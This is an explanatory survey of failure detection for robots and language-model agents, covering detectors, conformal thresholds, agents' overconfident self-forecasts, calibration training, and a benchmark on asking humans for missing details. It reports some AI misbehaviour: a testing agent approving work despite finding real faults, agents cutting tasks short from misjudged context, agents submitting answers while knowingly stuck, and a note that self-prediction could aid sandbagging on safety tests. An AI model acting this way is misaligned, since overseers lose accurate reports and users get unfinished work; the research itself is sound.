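Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built FAIL-Detect to learn only from successful runs, because robots can fail in too many ways to collect examples of them all. It scores how unfamiliar the current situation is. The version that worked best uses features of the camera images and the robot's own position. A network learns to turn these observations from successful runs into random noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. Unfamiliar observations tend to land far from the centre of that distribution, so the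 score is the squared distance from the centre. Another version, which also uses the planned movements, trains one network to imitate a second, random network on successful runs and uses the imitation error as the score.

*SAFE* (2025) detects failures from the internal activity of vision-language-action models, which are general-purpose policies that take images and a written instruction and produce movements. A small network turns the activity of the model's last layer into a failure score. One version adds up its outputs over the run, and another keeps a memory of earlier steps. Both learn from successful and failed runs, labeled only by how each run ended. If failures at different tasks look alike inside the model, the detector should also work on tasks it has never seen.

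### A threshold that changes during the task

A constant threshold works poorly for these scores because they can rise and fall even when the task is going well. Setting a separate 5% false-alarm rate for each step would not work either. If a run had 100 independent steps, more than 99% of successful runs would set off at least one false alarm.

Both detectors therefore use a form of conformal prediction that treats each run as a single example. FAIL-Detect uses one group of successful runs to calculate the average score at each moment and how much it normally varies. For each run in a second group, it finds the moment when the score rises furthest above the average, relative to that variation. It then sets the threshold using the margin that 95% of these runs stay within.

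Suppose the score averages 2 while the arm reaches for a cup, with a normal variation of 0.5, and averages 6 while it grips, with a normal variation of 2. If 95% of successful runs never exceed the average by more than three times the variation, the threshold is 3.5 during reaching and 12 during gripping. A score of 8 would set off the alarm during reaching but not during gripping.

Under the same conditions, the detector is guaranteed to raise a false alarm in no more than 5% of successful runs. The guarantee does not cover how many failures the detector catches, so a detector that never raised an alarm would also meet it.

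Xu and colleagues tried the changing threshold on an older detector, STAC, which checks whether a robot's successive movement plans agree. In a task where a successful run took 151 steps, STAC's average detection time fell from 352 steps to 119. In a two-armed task with a shifted camera, detection also came much earlier, but accuracy fell from 72% to 46%.

Checking whether a robot's plans agree can also miss failures, because a robot that has frozen in place still has consistent plans. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that adds a vision-language model to check the robot's progress.

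### Accuracy on familiar and new tasks

FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 50%. These figures use the best-performing score in each test, and any single version used across all the tests would do somewhat worse. On average, the best detection times were shorter than a typical successful run.

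In simulation, the simpler version of SAFE had an average AUROC of 0.81 on tasks from its training and 0.78 on new ones. On a real arm, with 13 tasks and 60 runs of each, it scored 0.87 on familiar tasks but only 0.64 on new ones. An AUROC of 0.64 means that, in more than a third of pairs of one successful and one failed run, the detector ranks the success as riskier. This was still slightly better than the best alternative, which scored 0.60.

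False alarms also increased when the researchers set the threshold on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones. The false-alarm rate went above the promised level in three of five sets of tests.

People watched recordings of failed runs and marked when they would have stepped in, and SAFE often raised the alarm sooner. In one simulated set, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step. The robot had barely moved by then, so the score probably reflected a difficult scene or instruction. Such a warning is still useful, because a handover is easiest before the task starts. But the comparison favours the detector, because in unclear cases the viewers marked a failure only after the robot had been stuck for a few seconds or had retried several times.

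### Could a clock do as well?

In many robot tests, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues until the time limit. If every success takes less than 20 seconds and every failure lasts 60, an alarm set to go off at 21 seconds will flag every failure and no successes, based only on elapsed time.

In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) built such a clock and calibrated it the same way as FIPER, a detector that combines unfamiliar observations with uncertainty about the next movement. The table shows balanced accuracy.

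| Task | FIPER | Clock | FIPER, on runs still going at a quarter of the maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 66% | 73% | 55% |
| Stacking | 73% | 50% | 60% |
| PushT | 71% | 97% | 53% |
| Pretzel | 85% | 85% | 67% |
| PushChair | 97% | 100% | Too few runs |

The last column is a better test of early warning. All the runs in it have lasted equally long, so a prediction based only on elapsed time would score exactly 50%. FIPER still provides some useful information at that stage, but much less than its overall results suggest.

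In a separate test with 816 new runs, Li and colleagues changed only the rule for when a run ended, and the clock's balanced accuracy rose from 50% to 96.5%. The clock does less well on measures that reward early alarms, because its alarms usually come late.

The SAFE researchers had anticipated this problem. For their AUROC results in simulation, they compared runs of the same task at the same length, and they ran each real-robot task for a fixed time. Li and colleagues found that elapsed time alone could still score 0.587 when they pooled different tasks, so the correction removes most, but not all, of its advantage.

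Elapsed time is legitimate evidence of a problem, since a person would also worry about a robot that was taking twice as long as usual. But by then the robot may already have made a mistake, such as dropping a cup. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers have not yet shown that these detectors give useful early warning, or that acting on their alarms improves the outcome.

*PREFAIL* (2026) similarly criticizes existing benchmarks for not showing whether a prediction comes early enough to intervene. It deals with robots that carry objects quickly without gripping them, as a waiter carries a glass on a tray. Its detector looks for unusual movement of the object relative to whatever is carrying it, which can begin before the object falls.

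Another way to gain time is to judge a movement before the robot makes it. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector that scores the current image with a network that predicts the result of the next few actions and scores that too. With one robot policy in simulation, its first alarm came on average 33% of the way through a failed run, compared with 64% for a version of SAFE, and its balanced accuracy was 77%, compared with 69%. With a stronger policy, ReAP did no better than SAFE. Its alarms came at 40%, compared with 38%, and both detectors were about 87% accurate.

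### When conditions change

All these guarantees assume that new situations resemble the calibration data. In the earlier example with nine scenarios, the cut-off was 0.31. If the robot moves to a home where instructions are vaguer and the right action scores below 0.31 half the time, its success rate falls from about 80% to 50%. The cut-off stays the same, and the robot gives no sign that the guarantee no longer holds. If the language model is confidently wrong in the new home, the robot may even ask less often.

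By contrast, FAIL-Detect could raise too many alarms when the scene changed. Xu and colleagues tested it on robots that folded a red towel and cleaned up a spill. They then crumpled the red towel and put a blue spatula beside it in the folding task, and used a green towel in the cleaning task. With alarm thresholds set under familiar conditions, most versions of the detector did worse after these changes, and some flagged nearly every run as a failure. Yet the robot folded the crumpled towel in 58% of runs. Xu and colleagues point out that many of the successes were slow or jerky, so some of these alarms may have been reasonable. In simulation, raising a camera by 10 centimetres degraded detection much less. The size of a change to the scene is therefore a poor guide to how much it will affect the detector.

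Recalibrating the detector in the changed setting improved its performance, but required 17 to 20 successful runs there. That may be practical when a factory introduces a new part. It doesn't help when conditions change unexpectedly, because the robot has to succeed repeatedly in the new conditions before anyone can rely on its alarm.

Robust conformal prediction instead allows for changes in conditions. Suppose no event's probability can differ by more than 10 percentage points between the old conditions and the new ones. A cut-off with a true success rate of 95% in the old conditions will then achieve at least 85% in the new ones. Allowing for this change makes the robot ask more often, and someone has to justify the 10-point limit. *When Environments Shift* (2026) combines this approach with generative models to plan safely in changing surroundings.

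Robots can also make their own calibration data out of date. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers robots that use conformal prediction to set their safety margins. When the margins change, the robots move differently, so the calibration data no longer describe their behaviour. The paper proposes a correction that borrows from robust conformal prediction. Yuan and colleagues handle a similar problem by recalibrating after their robot has learned from a person's corrections.

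In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare SAFE for changed conditions. They added runs with distracting objects, altered backgrounds and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data, then tested it under stronger changes, including new objects and tasks. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. On a real robot, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another.

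The extra data clearly help, but the first result is still poor. Always predicting failure would have scored 0.73 with that policy, though F1 favors such a rule because it gives no credit for correctly predicting successes. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee and may still fail under changes unlike those in the added runs.

A robot could also report unfamiliar conditions separately from predicted failure. FAIL-Detect already measures unfamiliarity but treats a high value as a sign that the task is failing. SAFE considers that too strict for general-purpose robots, which often meet new tasks and may do them well. A separate message could warn a supervisor that the promised success or false-alarm rate may no longer apply. The supervisor could then watch more closely or choose a safer task. Such messages would still need a threshold,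 and a robot that works in a different home every day might send them constantly.

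## Language-model agents asked to predict their own success

FAIL-Detect and SAFE look for signs of failure in a robot's camera images or in activity inside its model. A simpler option with a language-model agent is to ask it how likely it is to finish the task. If the answers were reliable, nobody would need to build a separate detector.

### Forecasts before a single task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models could predict their own success on 1,140 short Python programming tasks from the BigCodeBench collection. Models from three families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama) stated the probability that they would solve each task in one attempt, then attempted it separately. The instructions warned that failing after a confident forecast would be "a very costly mistake". The researchers turned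 off the hidden reasoning that some models do before answering, so that a model could not solve the task before making its forecast.

Every model overestimated its success rate. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

Most models still separated successes from failures better than chance, with an AUROC above 0.5. Suppose a model gave 90% and 70% to two tasks it solved, and 80%, 70% and 50% to three it failed. Pairing each success with each failure gives six pairs, and the AUROC is the share in which the success had the higher forecast, with a tie counting as half. The 90% forecast is higher than all three forecasts for failures, while the 70% forecast is higher than one and ties with another. That makes 4.5 out of 6, or an AUROC of 0.75.

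Barkan and colleagues had no human forecasts on these tasks for comparison. They cite an experiment by Cash and others on trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures, in which language models separated their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better.

### The contract game

In a second experiment, each model played a contractor who received nine offers in a row. Each offer was a programming task that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. The model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it attempted the task and received the result, and all earlier offers stayed in the conversation.

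All the tested models could solve the same half of the tasks, and none could solve the other half. A model that accepted every offer or declined every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per offer.

GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its decisions over the nine offers, and its average profit stayed around zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted fewer offers over time, about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. But its forecasts fell only a little, and its AUROC did not improve.

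Barkan and colleagues checked whether the models' decisions made sense given their own forecasts. The models almost always accepted offers above some threshold and declined those below it. The thresholds also fitted the standard economic account of a rational but cautious gambler. If *u*(*w*) is the value of holding *w* dollars, such a gambler is indifferent to an offer when its chance of success *p* satisfies

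*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

For example, if a gambler starts with nothing and accepts a bet to win or lose a dollar only when the chance of winning is above 60%, the gambler must dislike losing a dollar one and a half times as much as they like winning one. All the models were cautious in the sense that they weighted losses more heavily than equal gains.

Decisions that were rational given the forecasts still produced poor results because the forecasts were too high. Suppose a model predicts an 85% chance of success on tasks it can solve and 75% on tasks it cannot. It should accept a task of the second kind, because its forecast implies an average gain of 75 cents minus 25 cents, or 50 cents. But it loses a dollar every time, and these losses cancel what it earns on the solvable tasks. If it accepted only tasks with forecasts above 80%, it would earn the maximum.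 Sonnet 3.5 improved in roughly this way, by requiring more confidence before it accepted a task.

The experiment probably overstates how well the models judge their chances of success, for two reasons. The models were told that a failed contract meant they had been overconfident and should be more careful, which is a strong hint. The experiment also left out tasks that only some of the models could solve, which are presumably the hardest to judge.

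### Forecasts after every step

Barkan and colleagues then gave agents longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in software projects. The agent could use up to 70 tool calls (such as running a command) to fix each fault. It estimated its chance of success after every call and once more after submitting its solution. The researchers tested five OpenAI and five Claude models, counting a model with and without hidden reasoning as two.

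The researchers expected forecasts to improve as the agents learned more about each task, but most models' forecasts did not. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, had a clearly higher AUROC after submission than after their first step. Hidden reasoning did not improve the forecasts.

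The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and later fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail, so the gap between the two widened early and then narrowed. The forecasts would therefore have been most useful to a supervisor fairly early in the run. Several Sonnet models' AUROC rose substantially again when they reviewed their submitted solution.

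### Before, during and after a harder task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which on average require changing 107 lines across four files. The forecasts came from separate copies of the agent's model, which could read files but not change them. One assessor saw only the task and the existing code. A second read the record of the agent's work after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. A third reviewed the finished patch (the proposed code changes), and a fourth also reviewed the patch but was instructed to look for bugs.

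The table gives the average forecast, with the AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks actually solved** | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| 25% of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% of the way through | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| 75% of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
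| After the work, ordinary review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Almost all the forecasts were far too high. The Brier score measures their accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The forecasts made before and after the work all scored worse than this, between 0.26 and 0.77.

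The AUROCs are also low, and imprecise because there were so few successes. For GPT's ordinary review, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.70, which includes chance. All three models did slightly better before the work than when reviewing the finished patch, even though they had less information. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own, but Kaddour and colleagues think a plausible-looking patch may make the assessor more confident. In one task, involving a web browser's dark mode, the assessor that saw the patch gave it an 82% chance of success, but it failed. The assessor that saw no patch gave a 45% chance and identified the exact setting required as the main risk, since the agent had no reference to look it up in. An agent able to ask a person could have requested the setting's name.

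Confidence fell during the work in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". The drop was a poor warning of failure because it came before successes just as often. At each checkpoint, the average forecast for runs that would succeed was within five points of the average for runs that would fail. Claude's confidence fell slightly further on its successes (46 points) than on its failures (38 points). A supervisor who stopped the runs with the steepest falls would have stopped a disproportionate share of the successful ones.

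Gemini is a partial exception. Its forecasts from the halfway point onward had an AUROC of 0.64, but how far its confidence fell was not significantly related to the result.

### Asking for bugs

Looking for bugs made the forecasts more realistic for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues measured this by expected calibration error, which groups forecasts of similar size, finds the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps. The error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

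When forecasts are too high, lowering them all reduces the error, so that improvement might not mean the assessor had noticed anything new. The researchers therefore compared how far the forecasts fell for patches that worked and for patches that did not.

| | Fall for working patches | Fall for failed patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
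| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT, the new instructions lowered all of the assessor's forecasts. Rescaling its ordinary forecasts with a statistical formula worked much better, reducing the error to 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, the instructions seem to have added information, because the forecasts fell more where something was wrong. With only 22 and 27 successes, neither difference is statistically significant, so the result is promising but needs a larger test.

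In one example, an agent asked to make a book website return an extra identifier added a single line to a list of fields. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success because the line matched those around it. The reviewer looking for bugs read further, found that a later function would leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. The bug-finding review took about 23 steps and cost 52 cents per task, compared with 13 steps and 23 cents for the ordinary review.

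Favouritism towards their own work cannot be the main cause of the models' overconfidence. In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were each overconfident about both their own patches and the other's. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points.

Anthropic had similar problems when it built a system in which one agent writes an application and another tests it. At first the testing agent found real faults, argued that they did not matter and approved the work. An engineer had to read its logs and revise its instructions several times before its judgements became reasonable. He still found it much easier to make a separate tester sceptical than to make the writing agent critical of its own work.

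### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

The Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, while the assessors following Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro grew less confident. No model appears in both studies, so the difference could come from the models. GPT-4o, one of the older models, became less confident as it worked too. The studies also used different tasks, and those in SWE-bench Pro are harder.

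How the researchers asked probably matters more. Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent while it was working, presumably with its earlier forecasts still in the conversation. They also told it that 70 calls were more than the task needed. Kaddour and colleagues gave the record to a separate copy and told it to consider whether the agent had found the root cause and whether it showed signs of confusion. Those instructions and an unfinished patch gave the copy many reasons to doubt that the agent would succeed.

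The forecasts of success for Opus 4.5 support this explanation. They averaged 17% when three-quarters of the steps were complete, but 61% for the finished patches from the same runs. The assessor may have been counting unfinished work as a sign of failure.

The two studies also averaged their forecasts differently. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, every run is unfinished at the 75% checkpoint. Barkan and colleagues averaged by number of tool calls, and when an agent finished early, they carried its last forecast forward to the end. Their later averages therefore include forecasts for many completed solutions, which agents tend to rate highly. This could hide a dip in the middle of the runs, though probably not one as deep as Opus 4.5's. Asking both the working agent and a separate copy of it about the same runs would resolve much of this uncertainty.

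More recent work suggests that agents judging themselves still become overconfident late in a task. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), released in November, tested eight models as embodied agents, which carry out tasks by moving and handling things in an environment. Late in the tasks, all eight were overconfident about their progress, and seven were worse calibrated than they had been early on. A possible reason is that checking gets harder, because the agent has to verify both that its latest action worked and that it has not undone something it finished earlier. After the task, the models judged the result more accurately than they had predicted it, but they generally still overestimated how much they had completed.

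Besides asking models to state their confidence as a number, *Last Step Matters* (2026) measured uncertainty from the probabilities a model assigns to the words it writes and from the consistency of its outputs. It tested these signals on long research tasks, in which an agent searches for information and combines it into an answer. None of them reliably predicted failure early in a run. One likely reason is that the agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so doubts about the first had little to do with the final answer.

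*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the wider field, found that researchers still disagree about how well language models can judge their own performance. Better models will not necessarily end the disagreement. If GPT-5.2-Codex had solved 73% of its tasks instead of 35%, its average forecast of 73% would have been exactly right, even if it still could not tell which tasks it had failed. Models may therefore become less overconfident as they improve without giving more useful warnings.

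### Training confidence against the outcome

The models discussed so far had no special training in predicting their own success. Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to make better forecasts in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* Most of the tests took place in ALFWorld, a simulated home where the agent reads descriptions and types commands to complete chores.

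At every step, the agent writes an action and a number from 0 to 100 for its chance of eventually completing the chore. When the run ends, the training program marks it as a success or a failure and applies that result to every step, including any sensible actions early in a failed run. Earlier methods trained confidence on whether the current answer or step was correct. Hathidara argues that this makes little sense for long tasks, because many actions may be correct at any point and only the final result matters.

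Each forecast then earns a reward based on the Brier score. If *c* is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward is

1 − (*c* − *Y*)².

A forecast of 0.8 earns 0.96 if the run succeeds and 0.36 if it fails. This formula makes honesty the best policy. If the true chance of success is *p*, the average reward is

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²,

which is highest when *c* equals *p*. For a task with a 30% chance, an agent that states 30% earns 0.79 on average. One that states 80% earns 0.54, and one that states zero earns 0.70.

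The training method, GRPO, has the agent attempt the same task six times. For each step, it compares the attempt's success with the group's average success, compares the forecast's reward with the group's average reward, and adds the two results. It then adjusts the model to make the better steps more likely. Hathidara also added a small reward for writing the number in the right format and a term that discourages forecasts from bunching together or collapsing to 0 or 100.

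Four versions of this training lowered average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still completed about a fifth of its tasks. Hathidara points out that much of this improvement comes from learning that most steps belong to failed runs. Only about 6% of the untrained agent's steps came from successful runs, partly because failed runs are longer.

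The better evidence is that AUROC in the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that belonged to successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. A model trained only to use the right format showed no clear gain on either measure, so the gains came from the rewards for accurate forecasts.

The untrained model may already have contained some of this information. In separate tests on recorded runs, the probabilities it assigned to its own words predicted success better than its stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81 compared with 0.46 to 0.58. After training, stated confidence was the better predictor. The exact reward formula made little difference. On a simulated shopping site, six formulas gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, and training without any of them gave 0.56.

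### Does it predict the task or the attempt?

An agent can achieve a good AUROC by identifying which tasks are hard, by basing its confidence on how long the run has lasted, or by detecting that a particular attempt is going badly. A supervisor deciding whether to interrupt a run mostly needs to know whether the current attempt is going badly.

Position in the run is a serious confounder. Across all steps in ALFWorld, a rule that ranks earlier steps above later ones had an AUROC of 0.82 for the untrained agent's runs, while the agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74. The rule works because most long runs fail, which is also why the clock that Li and colleagues compared with robot failure detectors works. In the first three steps, the rule does no better than chance, so Hathidara concentrates on those steps.

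Testing whether an agent can predict the outcome of a particular attempt, and not just the difficulty of the task, requires comparing attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task six times and succeeds five times, then attempts a hard task six times and succeeds once. It states an 80% chance of success before every easy attempt and 20% before every hard one. Its AUROC over all twelve attempts is 0.83, but within each task it is 0.5 because the forecasts are identical. The forecasts distinguish the easy task from the hard one, but they don't distinguish successful attempts from failed attempts at the same task.

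The trained agent's improvement was mostly of this kind.

| AUROC in the first three steps | Untrained | Trained (four versions) |
|---|---|---|
| All steps together | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Between tasks | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Between attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |

In the last row, all four versions did slightly worse than the untrained agent on the tasks that allowed a direct before-and-after comparison. There were only 7 to 13 such tasks, so the differences could easily be chance. Hathidara had chosen this measure in advance as the test of success, and no version passed it.

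The training mainly let the agent use its knowledge of the tasks sooner. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent forecast exactly 50 at the first step every time, and began to rank the tasks by its chance of success only after seeing the result of its first action. The trained agent ranked them to some extent from the first step. The reward helps to explain this change. When all six attempts at a task fail, the lowest forecasts receive the highest reward, so training lowers the agent's confidence in that task from the beginning. The agent can learn to distinguish between attempts at the same task only from groups of attempts that include both successes and failures.

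Knowing which tasks are hard before work starts is useful because someone can then assign them to a person or a stronger model. But after a few steps, the untrained agent was already good at telling which tasks were hard. If a supervisor had let it attempt only the half of the tasks in which it was most confident at that point, it would have succeeded on 36% of them, and the trained versions did no better.

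In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the agent was better after training at telling successful attempts at the same game from failed ones in the first three steps. But its AUROC was still only 0.51, barely above chance, and a control could not establish that the confidence reward had caused the gain. A larger Qwen model improved slightly overall in ALFWorld, but too few tasks had both successes and failures to test whether it could tell attempts at the same task apart.

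If this kind of training eventually succeeds, it will also create risks. Barkan and colleagues note that an agent carrying out a cyberattack risks detection whenever an action fails, so one that knew in advance what would fail would be more dangerous. The same knowledge would help a model deliberately score below its ability on a safety test, which requires knowing which questions it could answer. For now, overconfidence would probably make such a model miss its target score by enough for testers to notice.

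### Stopping before the limit

Agents can also stop too early because they underestimate how much room they have left. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task gradually fills it. Anthropic presented Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to track its remaining space as a feature to help it manage long tasks.

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model, running in the company's coding agent Devin, began to take shortcuts or leave tasks unfinished when it judged that it was near the end of its context window, even when plenty of space remained. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and gave its wrong estimates very precisely. Cognition named this "context anxiety". Instructions to keep going worked only when the company put them at both the beginning and the end of the prompt.

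Cognition had more success when it switched on a version of the model with a window of one million tokens but capped use at 200,000. The model then behaved normally, because its estimate of the remaining space was always high. Cognition gives no figures for how often the problem occurred, but Anthropic found it too. Summarising earlier parts of the conversation to free up space was not enough for Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic had to start a fresh agent at intervals and give it notes on the work so far.

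The habit is weaker in later models but has not disappeared. Anthropic was able to drop the restarts with Claude Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, that model occasionally suggests a new session or cuts its work short in very long sessions, most often when the software shows it a countdown of its remaining tokens. Anthropic advises hiding the countdown, or else adding a message telling the model that it has ample context left. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still lists "finishing long tasks" as a topic for Fable 5.2 and early stopping as one for the smaller Haiku 5.5, both of which are current models.

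A standing message that plenty of context remains will prevent false alarms, but it will be wrong when context really is running out. Designers have a better option here than they do with forecasts of success, because software can count tokens exactly. If 40,000 remain and each step uses about 2,000, the agent has around 20 steps left. The program that runs the agent can track this count without showing it to the agent, and start a handover while there is still enough space to do it properly. It should not rely entirely on the agent to write the handover notes. When Cognition tried replacing its existing memory system with Sonnet 4.5's own summaries, the summaries sometimes left out important details of the task, and the agent's performance got worse.

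## Coding agents given a tool for asking a person

A supervisor can learn from a forecast of success that an agent may fail, but not why. A question can be more useful, because it identifies what the agent lacks, and a person may be able to supply it in one sentence. In April 2026 the data company Scale AI released HiL-Bench, a test of whether coding agents ask such questions when they need to. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) calls this skill "selective escalation". Most coding tests cannot measure it because they give complete instructions. When a test leaves out a detail by accident, an agent that guesses correctly scores as well as one that would have asked.

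### Making a task impossible without asking

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks. Half are software changes from SWE-bench Pro, the collection that Kaddour and colleagues used. The other half come from BIRD, in which the agent answers a question by writing an SQL database query. Annotators rewrote each task to create three to five gaps, which the researchers call blockers.

About 42% of the blockers are missing facts. For example, one task is to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of races, with no definition of "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one to filter for "countries in the Middle East", a list that different users would draw up differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

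An agent must not be able to guess the missing information or find it in the files, so the annotators rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries. Resolving one blocker also must not reveal another. The researchers kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking, and if at least one model solved it reliably when given all the answers from the start.

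Most of the gaps become apparent only during the work. An agent might open a database of schools and find seven similar rating columns, with nothing to indicate which is the "overall" rating. To test whether this exploration mattered, Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the database tasks and ask questions without opening the databases. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could look at the databases.

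The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human, but another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, stands in for the human. This model compares each question with a list of the task's blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns a prepared answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A question that covers two blockers gets an answer to only one, and a question that is too broad gets none. In a check against human judgements, the model recognised 91% of valid questions, and 97% of the questions it accepted were valid.

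A real colleague would be more forgiving of a vague question and would probably ask what the agent meant, but might also be slow, wrong or unavailable. The simulated human in HiL-Bench answers at once and is always right, so the benchmark tests whether an agent asks well under nearly ideal conditions.

### Question precision, blocker recall and Ask-F1

Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions on two measures. Question precision is the share of its questions that target a real blocker. Blocker recall is the share of the blockers that it resolves by asking. Ask-F1 combines the two as

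2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. In the researchers' example, a task has five blockers and an agent asks fifty questions, but only four of them each resolve a different blocker. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, whereas the ordinary average would be 44%. If the agent had resolved the same four blockers with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%.

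The formula treats unnecessary questions and missed blockers as equally serious, which can produce odd rankings. Suppose one agent asks fifty questions and resolves all five blockers, while another asks one question that resolves one blocker and guesses the rest. The first agent can finish the task but has an Ask-F1 of 18%, while the second has an Ask-F1 of 33% and will almost certainly fail. Whether fifty questions are worse than a failed task depends on how much a person's time is worth and how much the task matters, and the formula includes neither. It also counts repeated questions about the same blocker as relevant, so an agent could raise its precision without learning anything new.

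### How the models did in April

The researchers gave each model three attempts at every task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| | Solved with full information | Solved with the ask tool | Blocker recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32% |
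| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 58% |
| **Software changes** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 30% |

With full information, the models solved between 67% and 91% of the tasks. When they had to ask for what was missing, none solved more than 39% of the database tasks or 9% of the software tasks.

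The drop is so steep partly because an agent needs every answer. If a task has four blockers and the agent has an independent 61% chance of finding each one, it will find all four in only 14% of attempts (0.61⁴). Given three attempts, it will find all four at least once 36% of the time, which is close to the 39% of database tasks that Opus 4.6 solved. To find all four in nine attempts out of ten, an agent would have to find each one about 97% of the time.

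By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 should have solved less than 1% of the database tasks, but it solved 17%. Its successful questions were probably concentrated in a few tasks, or it got some answers right without asking.

Trinh and colleagues think gaps in software tasks are harder to notice because models can draw on so much ordinary programming practice. The agent can usually find a plausible way to fill the gap, so it does that and continues. An unfamiliar business term in a database task is easier to recognise as a gap.

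### Not noticing, not stopping and not asking precisely

To find out how the agents failed, the researchers had a language model classify more than 3,600 unsuccessful runs.

OpenAI's models mostly failed to notice the gaps. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, although each task had about four blockers. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another, it measured "stable economic conditions" with a column called economic_resilience, which, according to the supplied notes, did not exist in the live database. An agent that does not notice a gap has no reason to use the ask tool, and adding the tool hardly changed how these models failed.

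Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), announced by Scale AI, reported this in 9 of 20 database runs (45%) classed as "alignment failures", meaning the model pursued the wrong goal or made something up. The agent had no tool for asking a person in those runs. With the tool, the share was still 8 of 20 (40%). The sample is small, but this second result is more worrying because the agent could have asked.

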